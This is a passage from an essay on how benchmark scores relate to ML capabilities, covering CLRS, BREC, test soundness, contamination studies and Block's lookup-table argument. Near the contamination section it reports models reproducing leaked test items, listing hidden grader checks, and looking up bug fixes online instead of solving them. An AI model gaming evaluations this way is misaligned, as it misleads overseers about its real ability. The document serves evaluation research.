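Subramonian and colleagues give CLRS as an example of a carefully designed benchmark for expressive power. According to *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), it has 30 tasks from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Each problem takes the form of a graph, and the benchmark records the sequence of operations the algorithm performs on it. During training, a network can learn from these intermediate steps, called hints, as well as from the final answers.

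Suppose the task is to find the shortest routes from town A. The roads are 5 km from A to B, 2 km from A to C and 1 km from C to B. After one round, a standard algorithm has found distances of 5 km to B and 2 km to C. After the second, it has found the 3 km route to B through C. The hints contain the results of both rounds, while the answer contains only the final routes.

CLRS does well on several of the steps. Its tasks have exact descriptions, and builders can generate as many correct labels as they like by running the algorithms. Test problems are much larger than training problems, so a method that happens to work on small graphs is less likely to succeed. In *ORION* (2026), for instance, a text version of eight CLRS tasks uses 16 nodes for training and 64 for testing. There is also a theoretical reason for the size gap. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work on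 graphs whose local structure, such as the number of neighbours per node, changes with size. On such graphs, some solutions that training can reach do well at small sizes but fail at large ones.

Deciding which methods are acceptable is harder. A network that found shortest routes without using the textbook algorithm would have the capability "finds shortest routes" but not "carries out this algorithm", and its final answers wouldn't show the difference. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) treats success on CLRS as evidence that a network's reasoning matches the algorithm's steps. *FloydNet* (2026) reports a pattern that fitted the standard algorithm inside a network that had learned to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but notes that this doesn't by itself establish that the network faithfully executes the algorithm.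 This more cautious reading is better, because a match between some internal states and an algorithm's steps doesn't show what the network does with those states.

The settings can also remove part of the task. SALSA-CLRS is a successor to CLRS for graphs with relatively few edges. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* reports that the SALSA-CLRS baseline networks run at test time for exactly as many steps as the true algorithm needs on each problem. The networks don't have to work out when to stop, so their scores don't measure whether they can. Researchers may also train a separate network for each task, as they did for *FloydNet*, so a high average over the 30 CLRS tasks doesn't mean that one network can do them all.

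CLRS is also an awkward definition of expressive power, because its larger test problems measure generalization as well. A network may fail on them even if its architecture could represent the algorithm.

### BREC: pairs of graphs chosen by a formal test

BREC, the benchmark of 400 graph pairs on which Yang tested a method, excludes generalization from what it measures. Wang and Zhang (2024) built it in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* to find out which graphs a network can separate in practice after being trained to do so.

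Older datasets with the same purpose gave researchers little information. EXP's 1,200 graphs all come from three pairs of core graphs, with irrelevant parts added. CSL's 150 graphs are ten distinct graphs, each with its nodes numbered in 15 ways. Many recent architectures score close to 100% on both, so researchers can't use either dataset to rank them. In SR25, a network must give a different label to each of 15 graphs that 3-WL can't separate. Most networks get one in 15 right (6.67%), the same score as giving every graph the same label, while a few get all 15.

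Wang and Zhang wanted more variety and a wider range of difficulty. To find fairly easy pairs, they ran 1-WL on 11.7 million ten-node graphs. The test failed to separate 83,074 of these from at least one other graph, and they drew 60 pairs at random from that group. They took other pairs from mathematicians' catalogues of highly symmetric graphs. They built the hardest pairs with the method that Cai, Fürer and Immerman had used to show that, for every k, k-WL fails to separate some pairs of graphs.

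The table gives the number of pairs in each category and the number that each of three methods separated. The PPGN architecture matches 3-WL in theory, and I²-GNN did best of the 16 graph networks in the study.

| Category | Pairs | 3-WL | PPGN | I²-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: ten-node graphs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular: all nodes in a graph have equally many neighbours | 140 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
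| Extension: pairs that help compare ways of extending message passing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CFI: the Cai–Fürer–Immerman method | 100 | 60 | 23 | 21 |
| Total | 400 | 270 | 233 | 281 |

Rounding makes it harder to decide whether a network has separated a pair of graphs. Renumbering a graph's nodes shouldn't change most networks' output, but rounding can change it slightly. Earlier researchers counted two graphs as separated if their outputs differed by more than a small fixed amount, such as 0.0001. When Wang and Zhang tried that rule, PPGN appeared to separate 392 pairs. This is impossible, because PPGN is no more powerful than 3-WL, which separates only 270. Under the same rule, 189 of 400 graphs also counted as different from themselves.

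BREC's pass rule compares the difference with the rounding noise. The researchers train a fresh network on each pair, pushing its outputs for the two graphs apart. They then make 32 randomly numbered copies of each graph, match them up, and record the difference between the outputs for each match. Each output is a list of 16 numbers. From the 32 differences they calculate

T² = 32 · d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

Here d̄ is the average difference and S is a matrix that measures how much the differences vary. T² is large when the average difference is large compared with the variation. The network passes if T² is above 72.34 for the pair and below 72.34 when the researchers compare one of the graphs with renumbered copies of itself.

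If the noise is normally distributed, the threshold should pass about 5% of the pairs that a network can't separate. False passes seem to be rarer in practice. For example, 3-WL can't separate 90 of the regular pairs, and PPGN passes exactly 50 pairs in that category, which is its theoretical maximum.

BREC combines the two kinds of definition. A formal criterion, failure of 1-WL, selects the items, and training and scoring then work as in any benchmark. Unlike most benchmarks, BREC has a known theoretical limit for many of the systems it tests. An ordinary message-passing network should score zero and PPGN at most 270, so a higher score from either reveals a mistake in the test. Researchers can tell from such scores that the fixed threshold was wrong.

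The theory can also be used to measure how far trained networks fall short of what their architectures can do. PPGN missed 37 pairs that its architecture can separate, all in the CFI category, where the graphs are larger and information must travel further. OSAN, an architecture that uses random samples of a graph, could in theory separate all 400 pairs but separated 148. Training greatly improved some networks. DS-GNN separated 80 pairs with random parameters and 222 after training.

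Settings also affected the scores. DropGNN, which repeatedly deletes random nodes, rose from 177 pairs to 260 when the researchers increased its number of random samples from 100 to 1,200. Wang and Zhang list its theoretical score as 251, so either 251 isn't a true ceiling or some of the passes were false. They also report each network's best result from ten random seeds, not its average, because they want to find the upper limit of what it can do. This suits a claim about an architecture, but a user who plans to train a network once should expect a lower score.

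A very high score on BREC would show that an architecture, with suitable training, can separate almost any one of the benchmark's pairs. It wouldn't show that a single trained network can separate them all, since each pair gets its own network. A score of 70% also doesn't mean that an architecture can separate 70% of graphs, because BREC contains only hard cases. Among the ten-node graphs that the researchers searched, 1-WL failed to separate only about 0.7%. The total score also depends on the mix of categories. I²-GNN has the highest total, but SSWL_P does best on the CFI pairs, separating 38 of them.

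### Sound tests and complete tests

The triangle-counting network passes a benchmark without having the capability, while PPGN fails some pairs that its architecture can separate. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) calls a test sound if everything that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if everything that meets the goal passes. A sound test avoids the first error, and a complete test avoids the second. If P is the set of outputs that pass and G is the set that meet the goal, soundness means P ⊆ G and completeness means G ⊆ P.

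A benchmark can be sound for one goal and unsound for another, so builders have to state the goal before applying these terms. The table assumes that the labels are correct and that the pass mark for the first three tests is 100%.

| Test | Goal | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sums | Adds all 10,000 two-digit pairs | No, because a list of stored answers passes | Yes |
| Graphs with only four-node cliques | Counts purple four-node cliques in any graph | No, because counting triangles can pass | Yes |
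| Final answers on CLRS | Carries out the textbook algorithm | No, because another correct method passes | Yes |
| One pair in BREC | The architecture can separate that pair | Yes, apart from rounding errors | No, because training can fail |

A pass is informative when the test is sound, and a failure when it is complete. A network that fails on the four-node cliques can't count them in every graph, but one that passes may not be able to either. On BREC, a genuine pass proves that suitable parameters exist, because the researchers have found them, but a failure may only reflect poor training.

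Comparing overall rates can hide both kinds of error. Sunehag shows that

P(pass) − P(goal) = P(false pass) − P(false fail)

If 8% of attempts pass without meeting the goal and 8% meet the goal without passing, the pass rate equals the true success rate, even though the test gives the wrong result for 16% of attempts. A benchmark could therefore give an accurate average while often giving the wrong result for individual systems.

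If a benchmark requires a perfect score, adding correctly labelled items can only reduce the set of systems that pass. This can make the test sounder and never makes it less complete. Adding an item with a wrong label makes the test less complete, because a system that answers it correctly now fails. Lowering the pass mark to allow for wrong labels restores completeness, but more systems that don't meet the goal will also pass. Checking the labels is better than leaving the errors in or lowering the pass mark, if the builders have the resources to do it.

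Sunehag also identifies when an unsound test is most likely to mislead. If a test can be passed with less work than it takes to pass and also meet the goal, every way of passing with the least work misses the goal. On the 28-node graph of seven cliques, a program that counts triangles by brute force has to check 3,276 sets of three nodes, while one that looks for four-node cliques by brute force has to check 20,475 sets and then look for a fifth node. Training doesn't always find the method that takes the least work, but builders who leave such a shortcut available should expect some models to use it.

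## Ruling out high scores that do not come from the capability

Even after benchmark builders remove every shortcut they can think of, a model may score well by using one they missed, or because its training data included the test. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, conclude that a benchmark can test for a capability but cannot be part of its definition. In their view, a good score is neither necessary for having a capability nor enough to establish it.

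A model can have a capability without a high benchmark score, because most capabilities have no benchmark. For example, a model may be able to organise a particular person's calendar even though nobody has built a test for that. People usually judge such abilities from scores on broader tests. Some capabilities are also hard to benchmark because a benchmark needs a rule for correct answers before testing starts. Harding and Sharadin give the examples of writing beautiful poetry and making new mathematical discoveries. AI systems have since proved new theorems, and the proofs are better evidence of that ability than a score would be.

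Defining a capability by a hypothetical benchmark risks circularity. A defender of benchmark definitions could say that a model has a capability if it would score well on a suitable benchmark, whether or not anyone builds one. They would then have to explain what makes a benchmark suitable, and the natural answer is that it measures the capability being defined.

### Reliability, competence and coincidence

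Harding and Sharadin use three requirements for any account of capabilities to show why a good score isn't enough. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one forgery, he could have guessed. Correct answers about many vases would be better evidence, so the first requirement is reliability.

UNIFORM is an imaginary model that picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, so it can produce any answer, including the right one, by luck. If it chose from 50,000 tokens and one of them was "57", it would have a one in 50,000 chance of starting its reply to 23 + 34 correctly. Its chance of starting ten such replies in a row correctly would be about one in 10^47.

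The second requirement is to distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. Kevin may misjudge vases in a dim room without losing his skill. Likewise, a language model does better with solved examples in the prompt, and a trick prompt can make it write harmful text that it normally refuses to write, though its parameters stay the same. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the prompt and the method of sampling answers as background conditions, like the lighting in Kevin's room. Giving two models the same prompt isn't necessarily a fair comparison, since it may suit one of them better. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best and comparing those results.

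These two requirements suggest a simple definition, that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners already use this definition, but they reject it because of their third requirement, non-coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised their labels, or because he is separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

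### The conditional analysis

In Harding and Sharadin's own definition, a model M can do X, on a chosen way of testing X, if and only if this conditional holds reliably across the test questions under some set of background conditions: if aiming at X best explains M's output, then M succeeds at X. They call this aiming "trying", without assuming that a model has intentions. An explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what the model would have done with a different input.

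The extra clause rules out prompts that simply contain the answer, because copying would explain the outputs better than adding.

A proposed behavioural test checks whether a model was trying by changing its input. The output should change when the question changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details, such as the wording, change. The table applies this test to a model that has just answered 57 to "What is 23 + 34?"

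| How the model produced 57 | The tester changes 23 to 24 | The tester writes "plus" for "+" | Was it trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By adding | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 | Yes |
| By following an instruction to output 57 | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | No |
| By following an instruction to pick a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | No |
| By picking random tokens, like UNIFORM | Almost certainly changes | Almost certainly changes | No |

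One change of each kind isn't enough. The tester needs several rewordings, because a whole number picked at random from 50 to 60 will be 57 again one time in eleven.

The test deliberately allows a wrong output to pass, because otherwise a model could never count as trying and failing. Harding and Sharadin also admit that the test doesn't suit every capability. In translation, for example, any change to the input may call for a different output, so the tester may have no irrelevant changes to make.

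### The evaluation protocol

The definition leads to a procedure for testing models:

1. Choose a way of testing the capability, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its outputs.
4. Use a test fixed in advance, such as the two kinds of change above, to decide which outputs came from trying. Discard the rest, including any that are correct.
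5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it has the capability. If it doesn't do so under any of them, conclude that it lacks it.

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 100 sums under one set of conditions, and it gets 90 right. Sixty of its answers pass the test for trying to add, and 57 of those are correct. The other 40 fail the test, although 33 of them are correct. For instance, the model might answer 57 to "23 + 34" but 47 to "23 plus 34".

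| Invented results | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept: the model was trying to add | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Discarded | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| All answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The benchmark score is 90%, while the protocol gives 57 out of 60, or 95%. The protocol's figure is higher because the discarded answers were worse than average, with 33 out of 40 correct. If all 40 had been correct and the benchmark score were still 90%, the protocol would have given 50 out of 60, or 83%. So the protocol can raise a score as well as lower it. It measures success on a smaller set of questions, which might all be easy, such as sums without carrying.

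Harding and Sharadin don't set a pass mark for "reliably", so a tester has to choose one, as with a benchmark. They also warn that the evidence weakens as the protocol discards more answers.

That warning matters because a program that can't add could pass their behavioural test, taken literally. Consider again a program that stores the answers to 2,000 different two-digit sums and replies "7" to everything else. Suppose it recognises a stored sum however the tester words it. The tester gives it fresh random sums, changes a number in each one five times and requires the output to change every time. The program passes on a stored sum, because changing a number brings up another stored answer or a 7, and rewording makes no difference. On the 80% of sums that it hasn't stored, its output usually stays at 7, so the tester discards the sum. Nearly all the remaining answers are correct, so the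 program appears able to add.

The definition itself avoids this mistake, since looking up answers explains the outputs better than adding does. The fault is in the test, which checks only that the output changes. Harding and Sharadin's discussion also suggests a remedy, choosing changes for which the rival explanations predict different outputs. If the program has stored 23 + 34 but not 24 + 34, it should output 58 for the second sum if it adds and 7 if it looks up answers. The tester shouldn't require correct answers, however, because that would exclude failed attempts. A model that forgets to carry might answer 51 to 23 + 38 and 52 to 24 + 38. Both answers are wrong, but the second is one higher than the first, as it should be if the model is trying to add.

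A different problem arises if a model never tries. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the ability in place and only makes the model less likely to use it. They also imagine training so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems to have lost the ability. To handle this case, they would say a model has the ability only if it is actually likely to do something that would typically result in hate speech.

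### Early examples: entailment and causes

A well-known example of coincidental success comes from sentence entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on the MNLI benchmark relied on simple shortcuts instead of working out whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut was to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. This correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

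Training on MNLI did little to discourage this shortcut. The training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted it and 261 that didn't, so a model relying on it would have been right on 89% of them. Under the other two, narrower shortcuts, a model might assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, or any complete grammatical unit within it. The first would lead it to conclude wrongly that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".

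McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which fitted the shortcuts and half of which broke them. They tested four models that had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. The models were almost always right on pairs that fitted the shortcuts, but in most cases their accuracy was below 10% on pairs that broke them, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". In Harding and Sharadin's terms, swapping the two people is a relevant change that should have changed BERT's answer but didn't.

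Memorisation is harder to establish. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs test whether a system can decide which of two variables causes the other. Harding and Sharadin describe GPT-4 as having largely memorised this dataset, citing a study in which Kıcıman and co-authors gave the model the first columns of each row and asked it to fill in the rest. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 recalled 61% of the missing cells but only 25% of the rows in full, so "largely" seems too strong. Even if the model can recall an item, that doesn't prove it used recall to answer it.

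The dataset also has weaknesses unrelated to leaks. *Causal Parrots* (2023) points out that it has only 108 pairs, that its makers don't guarantee all the labels, and that high accuracy doesn't imply causal inference, especially when a model hasn't used the underlying data. For example, a model given only the names "altitude" and "temperature" can answer from what people have written about mountains.

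### Leaked and reworded items in current models

Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that searching the data for matching text misses paraphrased items, which still raise scores. Many recent checks therefore examine the model's behavior.

One way to check whether a model has memorized a benchmark is to let it keep writing after it has answered a question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this on four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, giving each a few solved examples and one test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their correct answers, none of which were in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with their reference solutions,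 in one case including the misspelling "examble".

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard doubtful answers instead of counting them as wrong, and the two rules can give very different results. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, but 158 of them had leaked. Counting those as wrong gives 6 out of 164, or 3.7%, while discarding them gives 6 out of 6. Neither is a good estimate, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked problems without the leak, and six problems are too few to judge by. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where the researchers cut ERNIE's score from 91% to 17% by counting leaked questions as wrong, it was right on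 more than 86% of the questions with no detected leak. Either it can solve many such problems on its own, or more of them leaked than the researchers could detect.

Other checks have found similar signs in finished models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a hidden wrong option in a multiple-choice question, which is hard for a model that hasn't seen it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a task in which Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. The task specified no vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

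Testers can also alter familiar items. The same researchers repeated a comparison on 89 coding tasks, using both the original tasks and versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals is a plausible cause, but the changed tasks may also have been harder.

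*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) shows how to separate these two causes. Xiao and Cheng compared older models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. On one benchmark, HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models did about 21 percentage points worse on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted an uncontaminated model's gap from each model's gap. After this correction, models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions did 18.7 points better on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no advantage. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on newly written questions detected them.

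A tester could try many alterations and report only the most flattering or most damaging results. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends settling on the alterations before scoring, as Harding and Sharadin do.

A model with web access can look up answers it never saw during training. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers later fixed, so the fix may be online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by Jain published by the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro instead of working it out. The model's scores dropped sharply when the auditors restricted web access and hid the code's later history, which showed that access to these sources had inflated the scores.

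### Block's machine

All these checks rely on finding an input on which the capability and its imitation give different results. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine with no such input. He argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and types the fourth sentence. It responds sensibly to anything, but the programmers wrote every reply in advance. Block concludes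 that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Changing the questions wouldn't expose the machine, because the new questions are on the list too.

Nobody could build this machine in practice. By one estimate Block considers, it would need 10^1500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of a concept, which fails if a counterexample is even possible. A longer test wouldn't exclude the machine, because the programmers could in principle prepare a longer list. Because people die, requiring the machine to continue forever would exclude them too.

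A more promising defence adds the condition that the machine must not rely on a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has given up a purely behavioural definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes an earlier step in the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

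For two-digit addition, Block's machine would be a table of 10,000 answers, which any phone could store. Harding and Sharadin would presumably accept that the table can add two-digit integers. They think that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, he could fairly be said to detect forgeries, because his method would work on every vase. Block's reasoning suggests that the table isn't adding. Both views can be right, because the table gives correct answers without a procedure for adding, and Block thinks intelligence depends on the procedure.

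Even a model with a trillion parameters couldn't store all the sums of ten-digit numbers separately, so if it gets fresh random sums right, a tester can rule out a complete table. But this conclusion relies on the model's size as well as its behaviour, which is a small step towards looking inside the model.

### Narrowing the claim to a task and a setting

Supporters of benchmark definitions can accept most of this and make a narrower claim. Subramonian and colleagues, who define expressive power relative to a task, distinguish the possible test cases from the probability of each. A claim that specifies both covers only cases of that kind in those proportions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) expresses a similar claim as f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f approximately matches function g on the set of inputs A. For two-digit addition,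 g is the sum and A contains the 10,000 pairs.

On this reading, memorisation can be harmless. Harding and Sharadin agree that an ability may be specific to a deployment, the setting in which people use the model. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised could sensibly employ him, even though he has no general ability to detect forgeries. A model can also have a general ability that it lacks in a particular deployment, such as the ability to produce harmful outputs when a perfect filter blocks them all.

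This reply works when the inputs are known and won't change. If customers can only choose from a fixed menu of 200 questions, a company needs only 200 correct answers. But programmers want a coding model to write code that nobody has written yet. If HumanEval's 164 problems have leaked, a model's high score on them may be accurate but is poor evidence that it can do this.

The choice of inputs also determines whether training on similar problems makes a high score misleading. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The second may solve the next problem by following a familiar pattern, even if that exact problem is new. *Benchmark Contamination* counts this as contamination too. However, following the pattern is useful to a teacher who wants answers to more problems of the same kind. The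 score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model can reason through unfamiliar problems.

### Looking inside the model

Narrowing the claim doesn't help distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour on every input, under all background conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test can't separate them either. Such capabilities have the same extension but different intensions, like "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". One possible pair is understanding what words mean and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together.

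Models' written working can reveal differences in capability that their scores don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only transcripts of correct answers, from benchmarks that had become too easy to separate models by score. Comparing transcripts in pairs predicted the models' capabilities better than a baseline did, while simple features such as length gave no significant improvement. But written working is also output, so Block's programmers could have stored it too.

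Harding and Sharadin therefore suggest that testers may have to examine and alter a model's internal states. A model that adds by carrying, for example, should have an internal state that records the carry. If researchers found a candidate and switched it off while the model was adding 27 and 35, the answer should fall from 62 to 52. A table of complete answers has no such state. Altering the state matters because, as with *FloydNet*, finding a matching pattern isn't enough.

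*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also describes a definition based entirely on a model's internal computations. Under this definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit (a group of connected units) that can perform addition, even if the circuit is never active. A model could therefore have the capability and still get every sum wrong. This definition may suit someone who wants to know what a model could do after further training or with an unusual prompt, but not someone who needs it to add correctly now.

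## Working out what a score allows one to claim

A score records how a model did on one set of items under one set of conditions. People usually want it to support a wider claim, such as one about other items of the same kind, a whole task like image classification, or a capability like reasoning. The wider the claim, the more assumptions it needs.

### From the test items to others like them

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start with two kinds of error. A model's empirical error is its average error on the n items of a test:

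R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. The expected error is the average over the whole population of items from which the test came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Researchers can calculate the empirical error, but they usually have to estimate the expected error from it. Three conditions together justify the estimate:

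1. The test items are independent of the model, which rules out using them as training data.
2. Every item is an independent random draw from the same distribution.
3. There are enough items.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 400 items right and the first two conditions hold. Its accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for its expected accuracy runs from about 71% to 79%. If the pass mark is 75%, the result doesn't show whether the model's expected accuracy is above or below it. A model with an expected accuracy of 73% would reach the mark on about one such test in five, and a model at 77% would miss it on about one in six. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point on either side of the measured accuracy would take about 7,200 items.

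A benchmark definition has to specify whether it refers to accuracy on the benchmark's own items or to expected accuracy on items drawn in the same way. If having the capability means scoring at least 75% on these particular 400 items, a model that does so has it, but another 400 items drawn in the same way could reverse the verdict. If it means having an expected accuracy of at least 75%, whether the model has it doesn't depend on which items were drawn, but the score is only evidence for it. Few people would want a capability to depend on which items the builders happened to draw, so the definition in terms of expected accuracy is more sensible, even though it refers to something beyond the score.

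When the first two conditions fail, the standard error can be misleading. Suppose the 400 questions cover 100 passages, with four questions on each, and the model always gets all four right or all four wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4.3 points. Or suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, all with an expected accuracy of 75%, and reports the one with the best test score. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the team can expect that score to be about 79%.

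Researchers can sometimes relax the conditions. Reusing a test doesn't always invalidate it, but it weakens the guarantees, so researchers may need many more items. In a time series, where successive items are rarely independent, researchers can replace the assumption of independent draws with assumptions about stability over time.

### From one dataset to a whole task

For wider claims, Freiesleben and Zezulka use the scheme M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. They take a four-step procedure from psychological and educational testing:

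1. State the claim precisely.
2. List the conditions under which it would follow from the scores.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

They also divide large claims into smaller inferences that researchers can check separately.

| Inference | From | To | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The test items | Similar items | The three conditions above |
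| Extrapolation | One benchmark | Other benchmarks for the task | Results carry over to other data and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | Benchmarks | The task as people understand it | The problem, items and metric represent the task |
| Predictability | The best models' error | The lowest error possible | The models are varied, the data are plentiful and the relevant facts are in them |
| Decision | A score | A practical use of it | The use serves its purpose, is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

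ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the main example. In its best-known challenge, a model gets five guesses at which of 1,000 classes a photograph belongs to, and succeeds if one of them matches the label. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and people took this as progress on image classification in general. That claim relies on the first three inferences in the table.

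The generalisation inference is fairly well supported. With roughly 100 test images per class, the standard error at an error rate of 3.57% is about 0.06 points. But researchers had used the same data for years and could have adapted their models to it. To check, Recht and co-authors built a new test set using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, even though their developers had the most opportunity to adapt them to the old data. Recht and co-authors therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how the images were collected.

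The evidence for extrapolating from a benchmark score is mixed. In one study, the ImageNet scores of 16 models predicted their ranking on other image-classification tasks almost perfectly. In another, six algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from it. But absolute scores fell sharply on new datasets, and even slight damage to the images could cause large drops.

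Conceptualisation depends on whether the benchmark represents image classification well. The challenge's organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make it harder, which is an odd emphasis for a general test. Each image has only one label, although about 20% have several plausible ones. The five-guess rule compensates for this but can favour less sensible guesses. If a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer" shows the dog sitting in a street, a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, while one that guesses the right breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks.

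Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong outside the benchmark. This makes it harder to justify defining a capability by a benchmark, because a pass mark is an absolute score. ImageNet scores give stronger support for saying "model A classifies images better than model B" than for saying "model A can classify images because it scored 95%".

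Rankings have limits too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change which method comes out ahead. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. This seriously limits rankings of language models, because rival developers use different training data.

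Drawing conclusions from low scores also requires assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers built 160 models to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds from surveys of their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best scores included 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Limits in the data could help explain these scores, though some researchers asked whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. The sample of 4,242 families was small for the 12,942 recorded features, and interviews revealed influences that the surveys had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

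Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower claim that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor. The same caution applies to a benchmark that every model fails, because only a theorem could show that no model will ever pass it.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their review shows how often researchers provide the support that wider claims need.

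| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Took items only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Took some items this way | Another 27.0% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
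| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

Two reviewers independently examined 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. Still, 16.0% is low enough that many readers must be comparing scores without knowing whether the differences could be due to chance.

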